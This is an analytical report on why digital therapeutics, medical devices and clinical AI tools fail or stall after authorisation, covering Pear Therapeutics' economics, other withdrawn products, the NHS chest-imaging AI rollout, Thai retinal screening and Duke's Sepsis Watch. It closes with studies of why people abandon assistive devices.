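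Giving an organisation a single budget, so that it keeps what it saves, has not been enough so far to make adoption widespread. PHTI cites a survey of 276 American organisations with contracts that reward them for keeping total costs down. Only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, and those that did used it alongside traditional care. This may be because most organisations deal with several insurers, and few will redesign a clinic for the minority of patients whose savings they can keep. If so, the survey is a weaker test of the wrong-pocket problem than it appears.

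Payment may still be close to necessary for tools whose benefits come late or go to someone else. Mass General Brigham developed a programme in which algorithms and non-medical staff, supervised by pharmacists, helped patients control their blood pressure at home. It showed promise, but PHTI reports that it was hard to expand, partly because it had no lasting source of funding. ACCESS now offers one, at $360 for the first year. If large health systems still stay out, the likely reasons are that the rate is too low or that they can't give up their ordinary fees, and raising the rate would help only with the first.

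## Products that passed their trials and were withdrawn

Pear Therapeutics is a good test of the claim that sound products fail because insurers won't pay for them. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed payers for its bankruptcy in April 2023. The FDA had authorised three of its digital therapeutics, and as a listed company, Pear had to publish figures that most start-ups keep private. We can use these to estimate how many prescriptions clinicians wrote, how many patients filled, and how many were paid for.

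### Pear's prescriptions

Pear Therapeutics launched reSET for substance use disorders in 2018, reSET-O for opioid addiction in 2019 and Somryst for chronic insomnia in 2020. In December 2021 it went public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money from investors to buy a private business. Rychlewski (2023) puts Pear's value at that time at $1.6 billion. Its 2021 revenue was $4.2 million. Pear counted more than 14,000 prescriptions that year, and patients filled about 51% of them.

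Pear Therapeutics (2022) published the most detailed figures in its results for July to September 2022. Clinicians wrote about 11,400 prescriptions, patients filled 60% of them, and payers paid for 49% of the filled prescriptions.

11,400 × 0.60 = 6,840 filled

6,840 × 0.49 ≈ 3,350 paid for

Pear was therefore paid for about 29% of the prescriptions that clinicians wrote. In about 4,600 cases the patient never got the software, and in another 3,500 the patient got it but Pear wasn't paid. At the average price of $1,345, the paid prescriptions should have brought in about $4.5 million, but Pear reported $3.5 million in product revenue. The rates probably don't all apply to the same prescriptions, but they give a fair idea of how many went unpaid.

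Refusals cost Pear a lot of money, but it would have lost money that quarter even without them. Its operating costs were $30.7 million. It would have taken in about $9.2 million if payers had paid for every filled prescription, and $15.3 million if patients had also filled every prescription written. Cutting all $10.4 million of its research spending would still have left a loss. Pear spent $17.8 million on selling and administration, or roughly $1,560 for each prescription written, and took in about $310 in product revenue for each.

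Above all, Pear needed more prescriptions. At $1,345 per paid prescription, it needed nearly 23,000 a quarter to cover its costs, almost seven times as many as it had. In early 2022 it was aiming for 50,000 to 60,000 written prescriptions that year (Healthcare Dive, 2022), but by the summer it had cut the forecast to between 35,000 and 45,000 (Pear Therapeutics, 2022). Between the second and third quarters, the fill rate rose from 56% to 60% and the payment rate from 45% to 49%, but the number of prescriptions hardly grew.

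McCann could reasonably answer that young companies are expected to lose money, and that doctors write fewer prescriptions for something insurers often refuse to cover. With assured payment, doctors might have prescribed more and investors might have been more patient. But Pear had little time to test this. *Pear Therapeutics’ Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), a teaching case from Stanford's business school, reports an operating loss of $123.4 million for 2022 on revenue of $12.7 million. Most of the revenue came from contracts with state Medicaid programmes. Tom Cassels, head of Rock Health Advisory, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *What Does Pear Therapeutics’ Bankruptcy Mean for PDTs?* (2023) that three payers supplied almost half of it, so losing even one contract would have hurt.

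Pear's finance chief gave the court a plainer reason for the bankruptcy than McCann did. According to a summary of his declaration by ElevenFlo, a bankruptcy information service, Pear could not raise enough money to continue, despite three rounds of job cuts. It had about $5.2 million in the bank and owed $30 million on a loan. At auction, four buyers paid a total of $6.05 million for its products, patents and other assets.

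### Did insurers refuse a good product?

After the bankruptcy, McCann wrote that Pear had shown that clinicians would prescribe its products, that patients would use them, and that they improved health and saved payers money. Pear had studies to support this, including one that linked reSET to savings of $3,591 per patient, more than two and a half times the average price of a prescription.

The savings are hard to take at face value because much of Pear's evidence compared patients' costs before and after they started the software. People often enter addiction treatment after an expensive crisis, such as an overdose, so their costs may fall afterwards even if the software has no effect, an example of regression to the mean. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether treatments are worth their price, left one such study of reSET-O out of its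 economic model for this reason. Fierce Biotech's *ICER says more data are needed on digital app treatments* explains that the patients had used unusually large amounts of care before they got the app.

Pear's estimates of the savings from Somryst also depended heavily on the comparison. Over two years, patients cost $2,059 less than they had in the two years before, but $8,202 less than patients who took only insomnia drugs.

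ICER's main objection to reSET-O was that nobody had tested it in a randomised trial. According to ICER (2020), the FDA had relied on an earlier study of the same lessons, in which patients used a computer at the clinic and earned quite different rewards. Most of ICER's panel found the evidence inadequate to show a net benefit, and most voted that the app was poor long-term value at its price. Pear's other addiction product, reSET, was tested in a randomised trial, but only the group with the software could win prizes.

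Still, ICER's price calculation was more favorable to Pear than the votes suggest. If the app kept people in treatment longer, and this effect lasted after the 12-week course, a fair price would be $1,100 to $1,400. Pear was charging about $1,200 after discounts. If patients dropped out at the usual rates after the course, the fair price would be much lower. So the dispute was largely about what happens after week 12, which Pear's short studies could not show. ICER does get some money from insurers, and a disclosure in *The effectiveness and value of digital health technologies* (2021) lists two health plans among the funders of its summary. But drug companies also pay dues for ICER's annual policy meeting, and anyone can check the weakness ICER found in the evidence.

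Many insurers took a similar view. Triple-S, in Puerto Rico, classed digital therapies for substance use disorders as investigational because the evidence did not show a better net health outcome. Premera, another American insurer, also calls them investigational. A Medicaid plan quoted by Tai and colleagues complained that follow-up was short and that few studies covered use outside a clinic. But MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, told doctors in *The Prescriber e-Letter* (2021) that such products had been shown to increase abstinence, and two commercial insurers, Highmark and Excellus, began covering Pear's products in 2022.

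Later assessments by PHTI suggest that the price and the condition being treated matter more than whether the treatment is software. PHTI's *Virtual Opioid Use Disorder Solutions* (2025) covers apps that add support, such as rewards or peer counselling, to treatment with medication. These apps kept patients in treatment slightly longer, but at $205 a month they cost more than they saved. Across all the virtual opioid programmes assessed, patients stayed in treatment an average of 13 days longer over six months. Pear's products were not in the add-on group, but they did a similar job and cost about twice as much over 12 weeks.

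PHTI reached the opposite conclusion about prescription apps for depression and anxiety. Its *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025) found that these apps improve symptoms more than usual care alone. It forecasts that at an expected $280 per course, about a fifth of Pear's average price, they would save commercial insurers a net $8.7 million a year per million members. The forecast comes from a one-year model, and the underlying studies mostly followed patients for only six to 12 weeks. Still, the report gives some support to McCann's complaint, because Premera classifies the two apps in this category, DaylightRx and Rejoyn, as investigational. If insurers continue to refuse these apps at $280, weak evidence will become a less convincing explanation for their refusal.

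Three kinds of evidence would help settle the argument about Pear. A randomised trial of the phone version, with the same rewards in both groups and a year of follow-up, would show whether the software itself works and whether its effect lasts. Contract renewals would show whether payers that had tried the products and could check their own claims data thought them worth the money. In 2021 Pear made a deal that tied payment to results with Prime Therapeutics, which manages drug benefits for Blue Cross plans. Those results would be more informative than either side's statements. Prescription records would show whether doctors prescribed the products much more once their state's Medicaid programme began to pay. If they didn't, insurers can't have been the main obstacle.

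On the evidence so far, the insurers have the stronger argument about reSET-O, whose benefit Pear had not properly tested. McCann is right that their refusals to pay made Pear's business more difficult. But Pear's costs were far too high for the number of prescriptions it could win, and the company would have failed even if insurers had paid for all of those prescriptions in full.

### Four other digital products

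Akili, the maker of the ADHD game EndeavorRx, gave up on prescriptions. It had gone public through a SPAC in 2022, when its revenue for the year was only about $0.3 million. In June 2023 it launched EndeavorOTC, a nonprescription version of the game for adults, at prices from $24.99 to $129.99 (Tai et al.). That September, Akili announced that it would move its whole business to direct sales and cut about 40% of its staff, citing the slow progress of insurance coverage. Revenue rose to about $1.7 million in 2023, still very little for a company that had been worth about $1 billion.

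Akili's direct sales did not depend on insurers, so they are a rough test of what patients will pay for themselves. Some people clearly wanted the game, but adults buying an app with their own money are a different market from children whose doctor prescribes one. The weak results for symptoms in EndeavorRx's trial may also have discouraged parents.

Better Therapeutics had stronger evidence and even less time to secure insurance coverage. Its app AspyraRx delivered cognitive behavioural therapy to people with type 2 diabetes. In a randomised trial with more than 600 people, HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, was about 0.4 percentage points lower after three months with the app than with a control app. The effect was modest, within the range of the digital diabetes programmes in the Peterson study, but doctors already use HbA1c to guide treatment. The FDA authorised the app in July 2023. By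 then Better had laid off 35% of its staff, and in March 2024 it dismissed the rest. The company had run out of money before insurers had much time to decide whether to cover the app.

Proteus Digital Health made a sensor the size of a grain of sand that went inside a pill. Stomach fluid activated the sensor, which sent a signal to a patch on the patient's skin, and the patch recorded that the patient had taken the medicine. In a small randomised trial with tuberculosis patients, the system confirmed 93% of doses. Health workers who watched patients take their pills confirmed 63%, largely because the health workers were off at weekends.

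Knowing that someone has missed a dose is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 2017 the FDA approved Abilify MyCite, an antipsychotic pill from Otsuka that contained its partner Proteus's sensor. According to its label, nobody had shown that it made patients more likely to take their medicine. Payers therefore had little reason to choose it over a far cheaper generic without the sensor. Proteus, once valued at $1.5 billion, filed for bankruptcy in June 2020.

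Woebot was a chatbot that led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly with replies that its staff had written in advance. In a two-week randomised trial with 70 students, published in 2017, symptoms of depression fell more among those who used Woebot than among those who got an e-book. About 1.5 million people eventually used the app. The company closed it on 30 June 2025, before insurance coverage became an issue. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also said that the agency had not kept up with AI and had not worked out how to regulate therapy products built on large language models.

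Her explanation is plausible, because a company needs the FDA's permission to claim that its product treats depression, while a general chatbot that makes no such claim can discuss depression without it. But a founder is more likely to cite regulation than competition as the reason for a withdrawal, and Woebot's scripted replies had also begun to look dated beside ChatGPT's.

Most of these products found new owners, usually at a small fraction of what investors had once thought the companies were worth.

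| Product | New owner | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| reSET and reSET-O | Harvest Bio in 2023, for $2.03 million including other Pear assets; later PursueCare | PursueCare relaunched both in October 2024 and updated the reSET app in September 2025 |
| Somryst | Nox Health in 2023, for $3.9 million | Nox Health added it to a sleep-care programme; how many patients use it is unclear |
| EndeavorRx and EndeavorOTC | Virtual Therapeutics in 2024, for about $34 million for the whole of Akili | The new owner continued to sell EndeavorOTC directly |
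| AspyraRx | Click Therapeutics in 2024 | Click planned to use the technology for obesity and related diseases |
| Proteus's sensor | Otsuka in 2020, for about $15 million | Otsuka kept it for Abilify MyCite |
| Woebot | None | The app closed in June 2025 |

Fierce Biotech's *Pear pulped* and BioWorld give the prices for Pear's products. Rock Health lists McCann himself among the buyers, so he evidently still thought some of the assets were viable.

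reSET's revival may have more to do with PursueCare's business model than with the software. PursueCare treats addiction online and can prescribe medication and offer therapy as well as the app, so its income doesn't depend on persuading each insurer to pay $1,345 for software alone. The app may be worth offering simply because it keeps patients in a service that already gets paid. According to AppAdvice, PursueCare still maintained the app in 2025, though an update doesn't show how many patients open it.

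### A wheelchair that climbed stairs

The iBOT was a powered wheelchair whose sensors and software kept it steady while it climbed stairs or rose on two wheels to bring the user to standing height. The inventor Dean Kamen developed it with Johnson & Johnson, and the FDA approved it in 2003. It had a clear benefit, though it isn't AI in the current sense. In the study behind its approval, 12 of 18 users climbed stairs alone, and the other six did so with a helper.

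The iBOT wheelchair cost about $25,000. In 2006 Medicare decided to cover only its functions as an ordinary powered wheelchair, not the stair climbing and balancing that were the reasons to buy one. Medicare pays for mobility equipment that people need inside the home, so it gave little weight to uses such as visiting a friend who lives up a flight of steps. Users had to find most of the money themselves, from savings, charities or the Department of Veterans Affairs, which bought the chair for some veterans. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2009.

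The payment explanation fits the iBOT better than it fits Pear. Users could see what the chair did on the first day, so they did not need a long trial to be convinced, and Medicare based its decision on what counts as a medical need rather than on doubts about whether the chair worked. But a buyer with a fixed budget could also have objected to the price, since one iBOT cost as much as several ordinary powered wheelchairs.

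The technology returned to the market in 2019, when Mobius Mobility began selling a new version. The FDA had made authorisation easier in 2014 by moving stair-climbing wheelchairs into a lower risk class. The original manufacturer serviced the old chairs only until the end of 2013, and after that users had to hunt for batteries and spare parts or go back to a chair that could not climb a kerb.

### An implant without a manufacturer

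Losing support is worse when the device is implanted. The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave a crude form of vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a small computer worn by the user, which turned them into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. The user saw flashes of light and needed training to make sense of them. After three years in a trial with 30 people, about nine in ten could locate a white square on a dark screen better with the system on than off. Eleven of the 30 had serious complications from the device or the surgery.

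The FDA authorised Second Sight's implant in 2013 under its rules for rare diseases, which require evidence of probable benefit rather than full proof of effectiveness. The implant cost about $150,000 before surgery and training. Medicare covered it in some regions, so cost was not the only obstacle. Few people had the right disease and were willing to have eye surgery to see flashes of light, and only about 350 devices were implanted worldwide. In 2019 the company stopped making them to focus on a brain implant, which might have helped far more blind people. In March 2020 it nearly ran out of money and laid off most of its staff.

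Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that several users learned only by chance that Second Sight had collapsed. When one man's wearable computer broke, the company could not repair it, and he got his vision back only because he found a used replacement. Another user needed a brain scan and struggled to get advice from the company about having an MRI with the implant. Second Sight later raised money and merged with another company in 2022, but the Argus II did not return to the market.

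An Argus II user could value the device every day and still lose the use of it when a cable broke, whereas a person who stops opening an app has usually decided that it isn't worth the trouble. The Argus II user then has to choose between leaving the implant in the eye and having another operation to remove it. Even a working device can cause problems, because doctors need technical information about it before they can safely carry out other treatment.

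For users of an app, the harm is usually smaller. Pear stopped filling prescriptions when it went bankrupt, but someone who had finished a 12-week course could keep what they had learned. Someone halfway through, or someone who relied on Woebot during a bad night, lost more. Apps also depend on their makers for servers, security updates and new versions for new phones, so an app can stop working while it is still installed on a patient's phone.

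A hospital or insurer that approves a device for long-term use is also relying on the manufacturer to survive, which clinical trials don't measure. Second Sight's three-year results were accurate, but patients could not have learned from them that the company would be gone before the implant wore out.

### How far these cases can be trusted

All these histories start from a known failure, which makes it easy to find a cause. Pear's high price looks like a mistake now, but if insurers had agreed to pay it, it might look like a bold decision. Statements by the people involved aren't neutral either. Founders tend to blame payers and regulators, payers blame the evidence, and consultants blame the sales strategy.

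A sharp rise in interest rates also affected the app makers at about the same time. Pear, Akili and Better Therapeutics all went public through SPACs in 2021 or 2022, just before or during that rise. In Vivo's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics* quotes an industry commentator as saying that some valuations had got "way ahead of the business fundamentals". Managed Healthcare Executive cites a 2023 Wall Street Journal count of at least a dozen companies from various industries that had gone bankrupt after merging with SPACs, and more than 100 others that were running short of cash. Some of the app makers might have survived with the same products and the same insurers if they had needed new money in 2020 instead of 2023. But rising interest rates can't explain why Proteus failed in 2020 or why the iBOT left the market in 2009.

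DarioHealth, which sells digital programmes for diabetes and other conditions, also made large losses but was still in business when PHTI assessed it in 2025. Tai and colleagues give its 2022 revenue as $27.7 million and its net loss as $63.8 million, or about $2.30 lost for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $5.90 for Pear. Dario sold to employers and health plans, then contacted their members directly, so it did not need a doctor to write each prescription or an insurer to approve each claim. One survivor proves little, and Dario also had more products to sell. A better test would take every digital therapeutic that the FDA authorised in, say, 2017 to 2023, record its price, evidence and sales method at the start, and see which ones patients were still using five years later.

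## What researchers saw inside hospitals and clinics

Insurance claims and company accounts can show that few people used a tool, but seldom why. Some researchers have therefore followed staff as they introduced AI, sitting in on meetings, reading plans and conducting interviews. This work often starts before anyone knows whether the tool will last, so hindsight distorts it less than it distorts the history of a bankrupt company.

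In 2023 NHS England, which oversees the country's public health service, provided £21 million through the AI Diagnostic Fund to introduce AI for reading chest X-rays and chest CT scans. The money went to 12 imaging networks, regional groups of hospitals that cooperate on scans. These networks included 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals, so the funding averaged about £318,000 per trust. Suppliers had to meet the medical device regulator's requirements before they could bid. The fund therefore gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether payment and authorisation were the main obstacles, because if they were, hospitals should have had the software running quickly.

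The evidence that it would help patients was much weaker. That same year, NICE, which advises the NHS on what is worth paying for, assessed this kind of software for patients referred by their GPs. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays*, NICE recommended that only companies, research budgets or non-core NHS funds pay for the software. Hospitals already using it could continue, but only alongside a clinician's review and a proper evaluation.

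### A year behind schedule

NHS England expected networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and hospitals to start using the software in December. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) gives the actual dates for the three networks studied most closely.

| | Contract signed | Software live in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
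| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| Network A | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Network B | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Network C | September 2024 | January 2025 |

The software was live in 24 of the programme's 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. About a third of the trusts still didn't have it 18 months after the planned start.

Ramsay and colleagues collected their data between March and September 2024, while much of this was happening. They held 51 interviews with network teams, hospital staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and training sessions, and analysed 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part. One of the other two had joined the programme late, and the other was having so much trouble with the software that it had no time to take part, so the study probably understates the problems. The researchers studied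 only six trusts in depth, held their interviews by video call, spoke to no patients, and could not observe daily use because the software arrived too late.

### From tender to contract

Each network chose one product for all its trusts. It first had to assemble a panel of people who understood radiology, hospital IT, data protection and purchasing. Networks with established local relationships found these people more easily. Each panel received four to nine tenders, and some members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of technical material but rarely adapted it to the network's hospitals. Some of their diagrams showed the software connecting to different IT systems from the ones the network had described.

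An English panel working from documents had to rely on the supplier's claims, and its members thought a demonstration on their own systems would have helped. The Norwegian hospital trust that bought BoneView tested the software on its own X-rays, and its clinicians began to trust it.

The panels usually gave quality more weight than price. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, report that quality counted for 40% to 80% of the score, and that one winning product ranked seventh on price. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks, and two won contracts. Losing suppliers then contacted every network. Some wanted feedback for their next bid, while others alleged bias or brought legal challenges. A consultant radiologist told Ramsay and colleagues that these challenges had been "the lengthiest bit" and that the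 initial selection had been quick.

The networks then found they had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some networks appointed a lead trust to sign, and the other trusts agreed to adopt its contract. In other networks, each trust completed its own contract. According to Ramsay and colleagues, these arrangements delayed preparations by several weeks.

### Connecting the software and getting it approved

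Radiology departments use one system to store images and another to manage appointments, worklists and reports. AI software has to exchange data with both. Trusts in the same network often had systems from different suppliers, so staff had to connect the software separately at each trust. One network had already bought a single image system for all its hospitals. Its lead told Ramsay and colleagues that a colleague had compared such projects elsewhere to "skateboarding on gravel" and the project in this network to skateboarding on concrete. Another network used the AI programme as an opportunity to move to a common system, which delayed the AI but should make the next product easier to install.

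Trusts also had their own forms and committees for data protection and patient safety, and many would not accept another trust's paperwork. Some committees met infrequently, so a finished document could wait weeks for approval. One trust avoided the wait by inviting its clinical safety officer to assess the hazards during an extended project meeting.

A consultant radiologist who led a network complained that the approval process changed nothing and was "just a necessary hurdle", but it did sometimes find real problems. One site's hazard assessment showed that staff had no individual access rights to the diagnostic system, so people could open the AI results without any training. The site decided to keep a formal training log, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

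Most networks trained staff through "super users", clinicians who learned from the supplier and then taught their colleagues. Not everyone had been trained by October 2024. Some trained staff wanted more practice on real cases, and one radiographer had not found time to look for the online course. Senior clinicians also asked who would be responsible if a patient's disease was missed, but they did not get an answer in the training.

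Staff learned to form their own opinion of the image before looking at the AI result. This reduces the risk that they copy the software, but checking the result adds a step to each reading. The software can still save time by moving urgent images up the queue, or by catching something that would have brought the patient back later. A department that bought it mainly to shorten each reading would probably be disappointed.

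Someone also had to coordinate this work. A few trusts had a dedicated project manager, and a network manager told Ramsay and colleagues that one of these trusts was "flying ahead". Elsewhere, radiographers, radiology managers or IT staff coordinated it on top of their own jobs. One radiographer said they were "literally just treading water" and learned what was needed only when somebody asked why it had not been done.

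### What changed once the software was live

The same team then studied the software in use. In their protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues planned to study three trusts in detail and up to nine more in less detail, and to interview patients and staff. Three of the researchers summarise the results in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026).

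Staff mostly liked the software and valued it as a second pair of eyes. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer, and hospitals were more likely to report these within 24 hours than less urgent ones. But the number of patients sent for follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the researchers could not establish why. Results were better where there was no serious shortage of CT capacity. This fits the LungIMPACT researchers' explanation of why faster X-ray reports did not lead to faster diagnoses in their study.

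In the economic analysis, costs were lower and health was slightly better than just before the software arrived. Kevin Herbert, one of the researchers, called the health gain negligible. The lower costs are hard to attribute to AI, because hospitals were changing other things at the same time. In the first phase, Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks were introducing standard reporting codes or reorganising their reporting services, and that some of these changes reduced backlogs before the AI was switched on.

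Staff impressions can't isolate the software's effect either. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a separate NHS interview study, found that staff thought prioritisation had largely succeeded in getting patients with suspicious X-rays to a CT scan sooner. Both interviewed patients with lung cancer were scanned within days, but interviews can't show how long they would have waited without the software. LungIMPACT did compare waits for a CT scan with and without the alerts, and they were the same.

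In June 2026, three months after the Nuffield Trust interview, the UK government announced its £20 million rollout to the rest of England's trusts. The money comes from the same fund and is close to the original sum. If it were split evenly among the 58 trusts outside the first round, each would get about £345,000, or less if some of it also has to go towards renewing existing licences. The government says the tools have already given more than four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. That figure presumably counts everyone whose X-ray went through the software, since nobody could know how long each person would otherwise have waited.

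Six of the networks chose software from Harrison.ai, an Australian company. In *From Pilot to National Infrastructure*, the company says that more than 58 NHS trusts and health boards now use the software. That is substantial adoption, but it is too early to tell whether it will last. Public money paid for the first contracts, and hospitals have not yet shown that they would renew them from their own budgets. One trust has already lost its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

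### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

The English hospitals had reliable electricity, fast connections and trained radiographers. Conditions were harder in the Thai clinics where Google tested its software for detecting diabetic eye disease. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could give a result within minutes.

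In a 2019 study of about 25,000 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the AI had detected 97% of cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for human graders. But the study included only photographs clear enough to grade.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google visited 11 clinics between November 2018 and August 2019 to interview nurses and observe screening. Only two clinics had a screening room they could darken. Darkness helps the pupils widen, which makes the photograph clearer. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to assess. Its designers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong results, so it could reject a slightly blurred photograph even when the disease was visible.

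The study's rules required patients with a rejected image to see an eye specialist at another hospital. For some, this meant a long journey and a day without pay, and often their eyes turned out to be healthy. Nurses repeatedly tried to get a usable photograph, and at some clinics they discouraged patients from joining the study. Images also took a minute or more to upload on slow connections. At one clinic, a two-hour internet failure cut the number of people screened that day from about 200 to 100.

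As a result, the team changed the rule so that specialists looked at rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel. The change was small, but more accuracy testing on good photographs would not have shown that it was necessary.

Later results were better. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where the software worked in real time and specialists checked its results. It detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening eye disease, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same images. Both methods correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease. The software therefore remained accurate in ordinary clinics, although 31.5% of patients still needed a referral, including those with unusable photographs or poor eyesight. In a 2023 Thai economic model, the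 AI cost slightly less per person than trained human graders and produced almost the same health outcomes.

Google said in 2024 that partners in India and Thailand would provide six million screenings over ten years at no charge to patients. That averages 600,000 a year, enough to reach fewer than one in 100 of the roughly 100 million people with diabetes in the two countries. The Thai clinics solved many of their early problems, but that alone did not make screening widespread.

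### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the difficulty was getting busy doctors to respond. The hospital developed its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and introduced it in the emergency department in November 2018. Emergency doctors already received plenty of alerts, so a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched a list of patients on a tablet and phoned the doctor when someone was at high risk. If the doctor agreed that the patient probably had sepsis, the nurse tracked whether treatment was on time.

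Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the project for the research institute Data & Society, found that the nurses did a lot of work beyond passing on scores. The calls reversed the usual hierarchy, because a nurse from another department was suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor who had seen the patient, and some doctors resented this. The scores came without explanations, so nurses read the patient's record before calling to have something clinical to discuss. They learned when doctors were likely to be free and how to raise the subject without seeming to question their judgement.

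Duke had planned the phone calls, but nobody had planned this extra work or given the nurses time for it. Elish and Watkins call it repair work because it mends the disruption that a new technology causes. A hospital that bought the same model without such nurses might get much less from it, even with identical predictions. We don't know how much less, because the study covered one hospital and did not compare patients with and without the nurses' efforts. A large effect is plausible given Penda's experience with coaching in Nairobi, where clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved once colleagues encouraged them.

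### What local integration costs

Few studies measure what this work costs. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* describes a review of 31 economic studies of radiology AI. Nearly all found the tool cost-effective, but fewer than half included the cost of adopting it, and only one followed long-term outcomes. Hospitals also differ so much in how they work that each has to redo the business case.

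Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke reported in 2017 that it cost $217,138 to validate software that identifies patients at risk of kidney failure and to fit it into clinical work. They estimated that American hospital groups would spend $38.8 million in total if each repeated the work. Much of that would pay for nearly identical tasks. The estimate is old and covers one product, but the English trusts' separate safety forms and IT connections suggest that such duplication is still common.

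Some tasks cost little in wages but can delay a project for months. At Stanford, an audit of models that predict which patients may die within a year took 115 hours of staff time, or about three working weeks for one person. It lasted eight to ten months because several people had to fit it around other duties.

The English figures are incomplete for a similar reason. Herbert told Nuffield Trust that implementation costs were quite modest for a radiology department, but that the figures had notable gaps because trusts had reported costs after the event. Ramsay and colleagues identified no extra funding in the first phase for deployment, staff training or safety approvals, which came out of existing budgets and staff time. If a radiologist spends a day a week managing the project, the trust's accounts may show no additional cost even though patients wait longer for their reports. Most of the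 expected savings, such as cheaper treatment after an earlier diagnosis, would go to other departments.

The hospital also has to pay for subscriptions, data storage and technical support for as long as it uses the software. These payments can start well before patients benefit. One network lead worried about wasting a two-year contract on a slow installation. If such a contract had started when Network A signed, six to nine of its 24 months would have passed before the software was live.

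### Which barrier mattered most?

Fieldwork tends to produce long, unranked lists of barriers. Ramsay and colleagues mention problems ranging from junior doctors' strikes to a shortage of data analysts, and readers can't tell whether fixing a given problem would have saved a week or six months. The NASSS framework, which guided their analysis, sorts problems by type but does not measure their effects. People also tend to describe the obstacles in their own part of the job, so researchers who interview more radiologists will hear more about radiology.

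In the three closely studied networks, the contracts were four, six and ten months late, and the first hospitals went live nine, seven and 13 months late. About two thirds of the total delay (20 of 29 months) had built up before the contracts were signed, which suggests that purchasing was a bigger cause than IT or training in these networks. This is only a rough guide, because some preparation began before the contracts were signed and the original timetable was very optimistic, allowing about five months from the fund's launch to first use. Problems that delay a launch may also differ from those that later make people give up a tool.

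Funding wasn't enough to make installation fast, but it may have been necessary for it to happen at all. Two thirds of the trusts had working software within two years of the fund's launch, which is still quick compared with the 17 years often quoted for adopting new medical practices. The study didn't include similar trusts without funding, so it can't show how many would have bought the software anyway.

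The case for project managers is plausible but has a similar weakness, because trusts that could spare one may also have had better IT and more staff. The extension to the remaining trusts would be a good opportunity to test whether project managers make a difference. NHS England could buy the software centrally, as Ramsay and colleagues suggest considering, and pay for project managers at half the trusts, chosen at random. Comparing when the two groups went live would show how much time a project manager saves. The government's announcement mentions no such comparison.

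## Why patients and clinicians stop using a tool

Patients and clinicians keep using a tool only if it is worth the trouble. Researchers have studied this longest for assistive devices such as wheelchairs and hearing aids. In *Predictors of assistive technology abandonment*, Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities, who had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. Abandonment was more likely if nobody had considered the user's opinion when choosing the device, if the device had been easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if the user's needs or priorities had changed.

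Devices that are easy to get are abandoned more often, perhaps because people who get one quickly have had little chance to find out whether it suits them. A programme that hands out devices freely could therefore have more abandoned devices but also help more people.

People gave up devices most often in the first year and again after five years. The early peak fits the view that daily use takes more effort than it's worth, since people find that out quickly. The later peak is probably due more to worn-out devices and changed needs.

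### Devices that people no longer need

Giving up a device can be a good sign. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (Ro, An and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten South Koreans who had had a stroke nearly 14 years earlier, on average. All five who had used a walker had stopped, and the only reason they gave was that they had recovered enough to manage without it. But four of the six who had worn an ankle brace had stopped because it no longer fitted their limb, which kept changing.

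Ro and colleagues call the first case discontinuation and the second abandonment. The two are often hard to separate. Eight of ten people had given up a manual wheelchair, and they mentioned their recovery but also the wheelchair's cost, its bulk and its replacement by another device. They were also recalling decisions made many years earlier.

Some people never start using the device they are given. Ro and colleagues cite an Italian survey of 749 people, of whom 17.9% had given up their device within seven months. But 40% of that group had never used it, so only about 11% of all respondents had started and then stopped. Better training after delivery might have helped those who stopped, while those who never started may have needed a different device or none.

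### Arms, hearing aids and communication aids

Later figures vary too much to quote a single abandonment rate. For artificial arms, *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm* cites a review of 25 years of research that found 26% of adults gave up arms powered by their own body movements and 23% gave up myoelectric arms, which respond to electrical signals from the muscles. *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation* cites much higher rates, 50% for body-powered hooks and 39% for myoelectric hands. The place of the amputation seems to matter more than the type of device, since the same paper gives a rejection rate of 6% among people who lost an arm below the elbow and 57% among those who lost it above.

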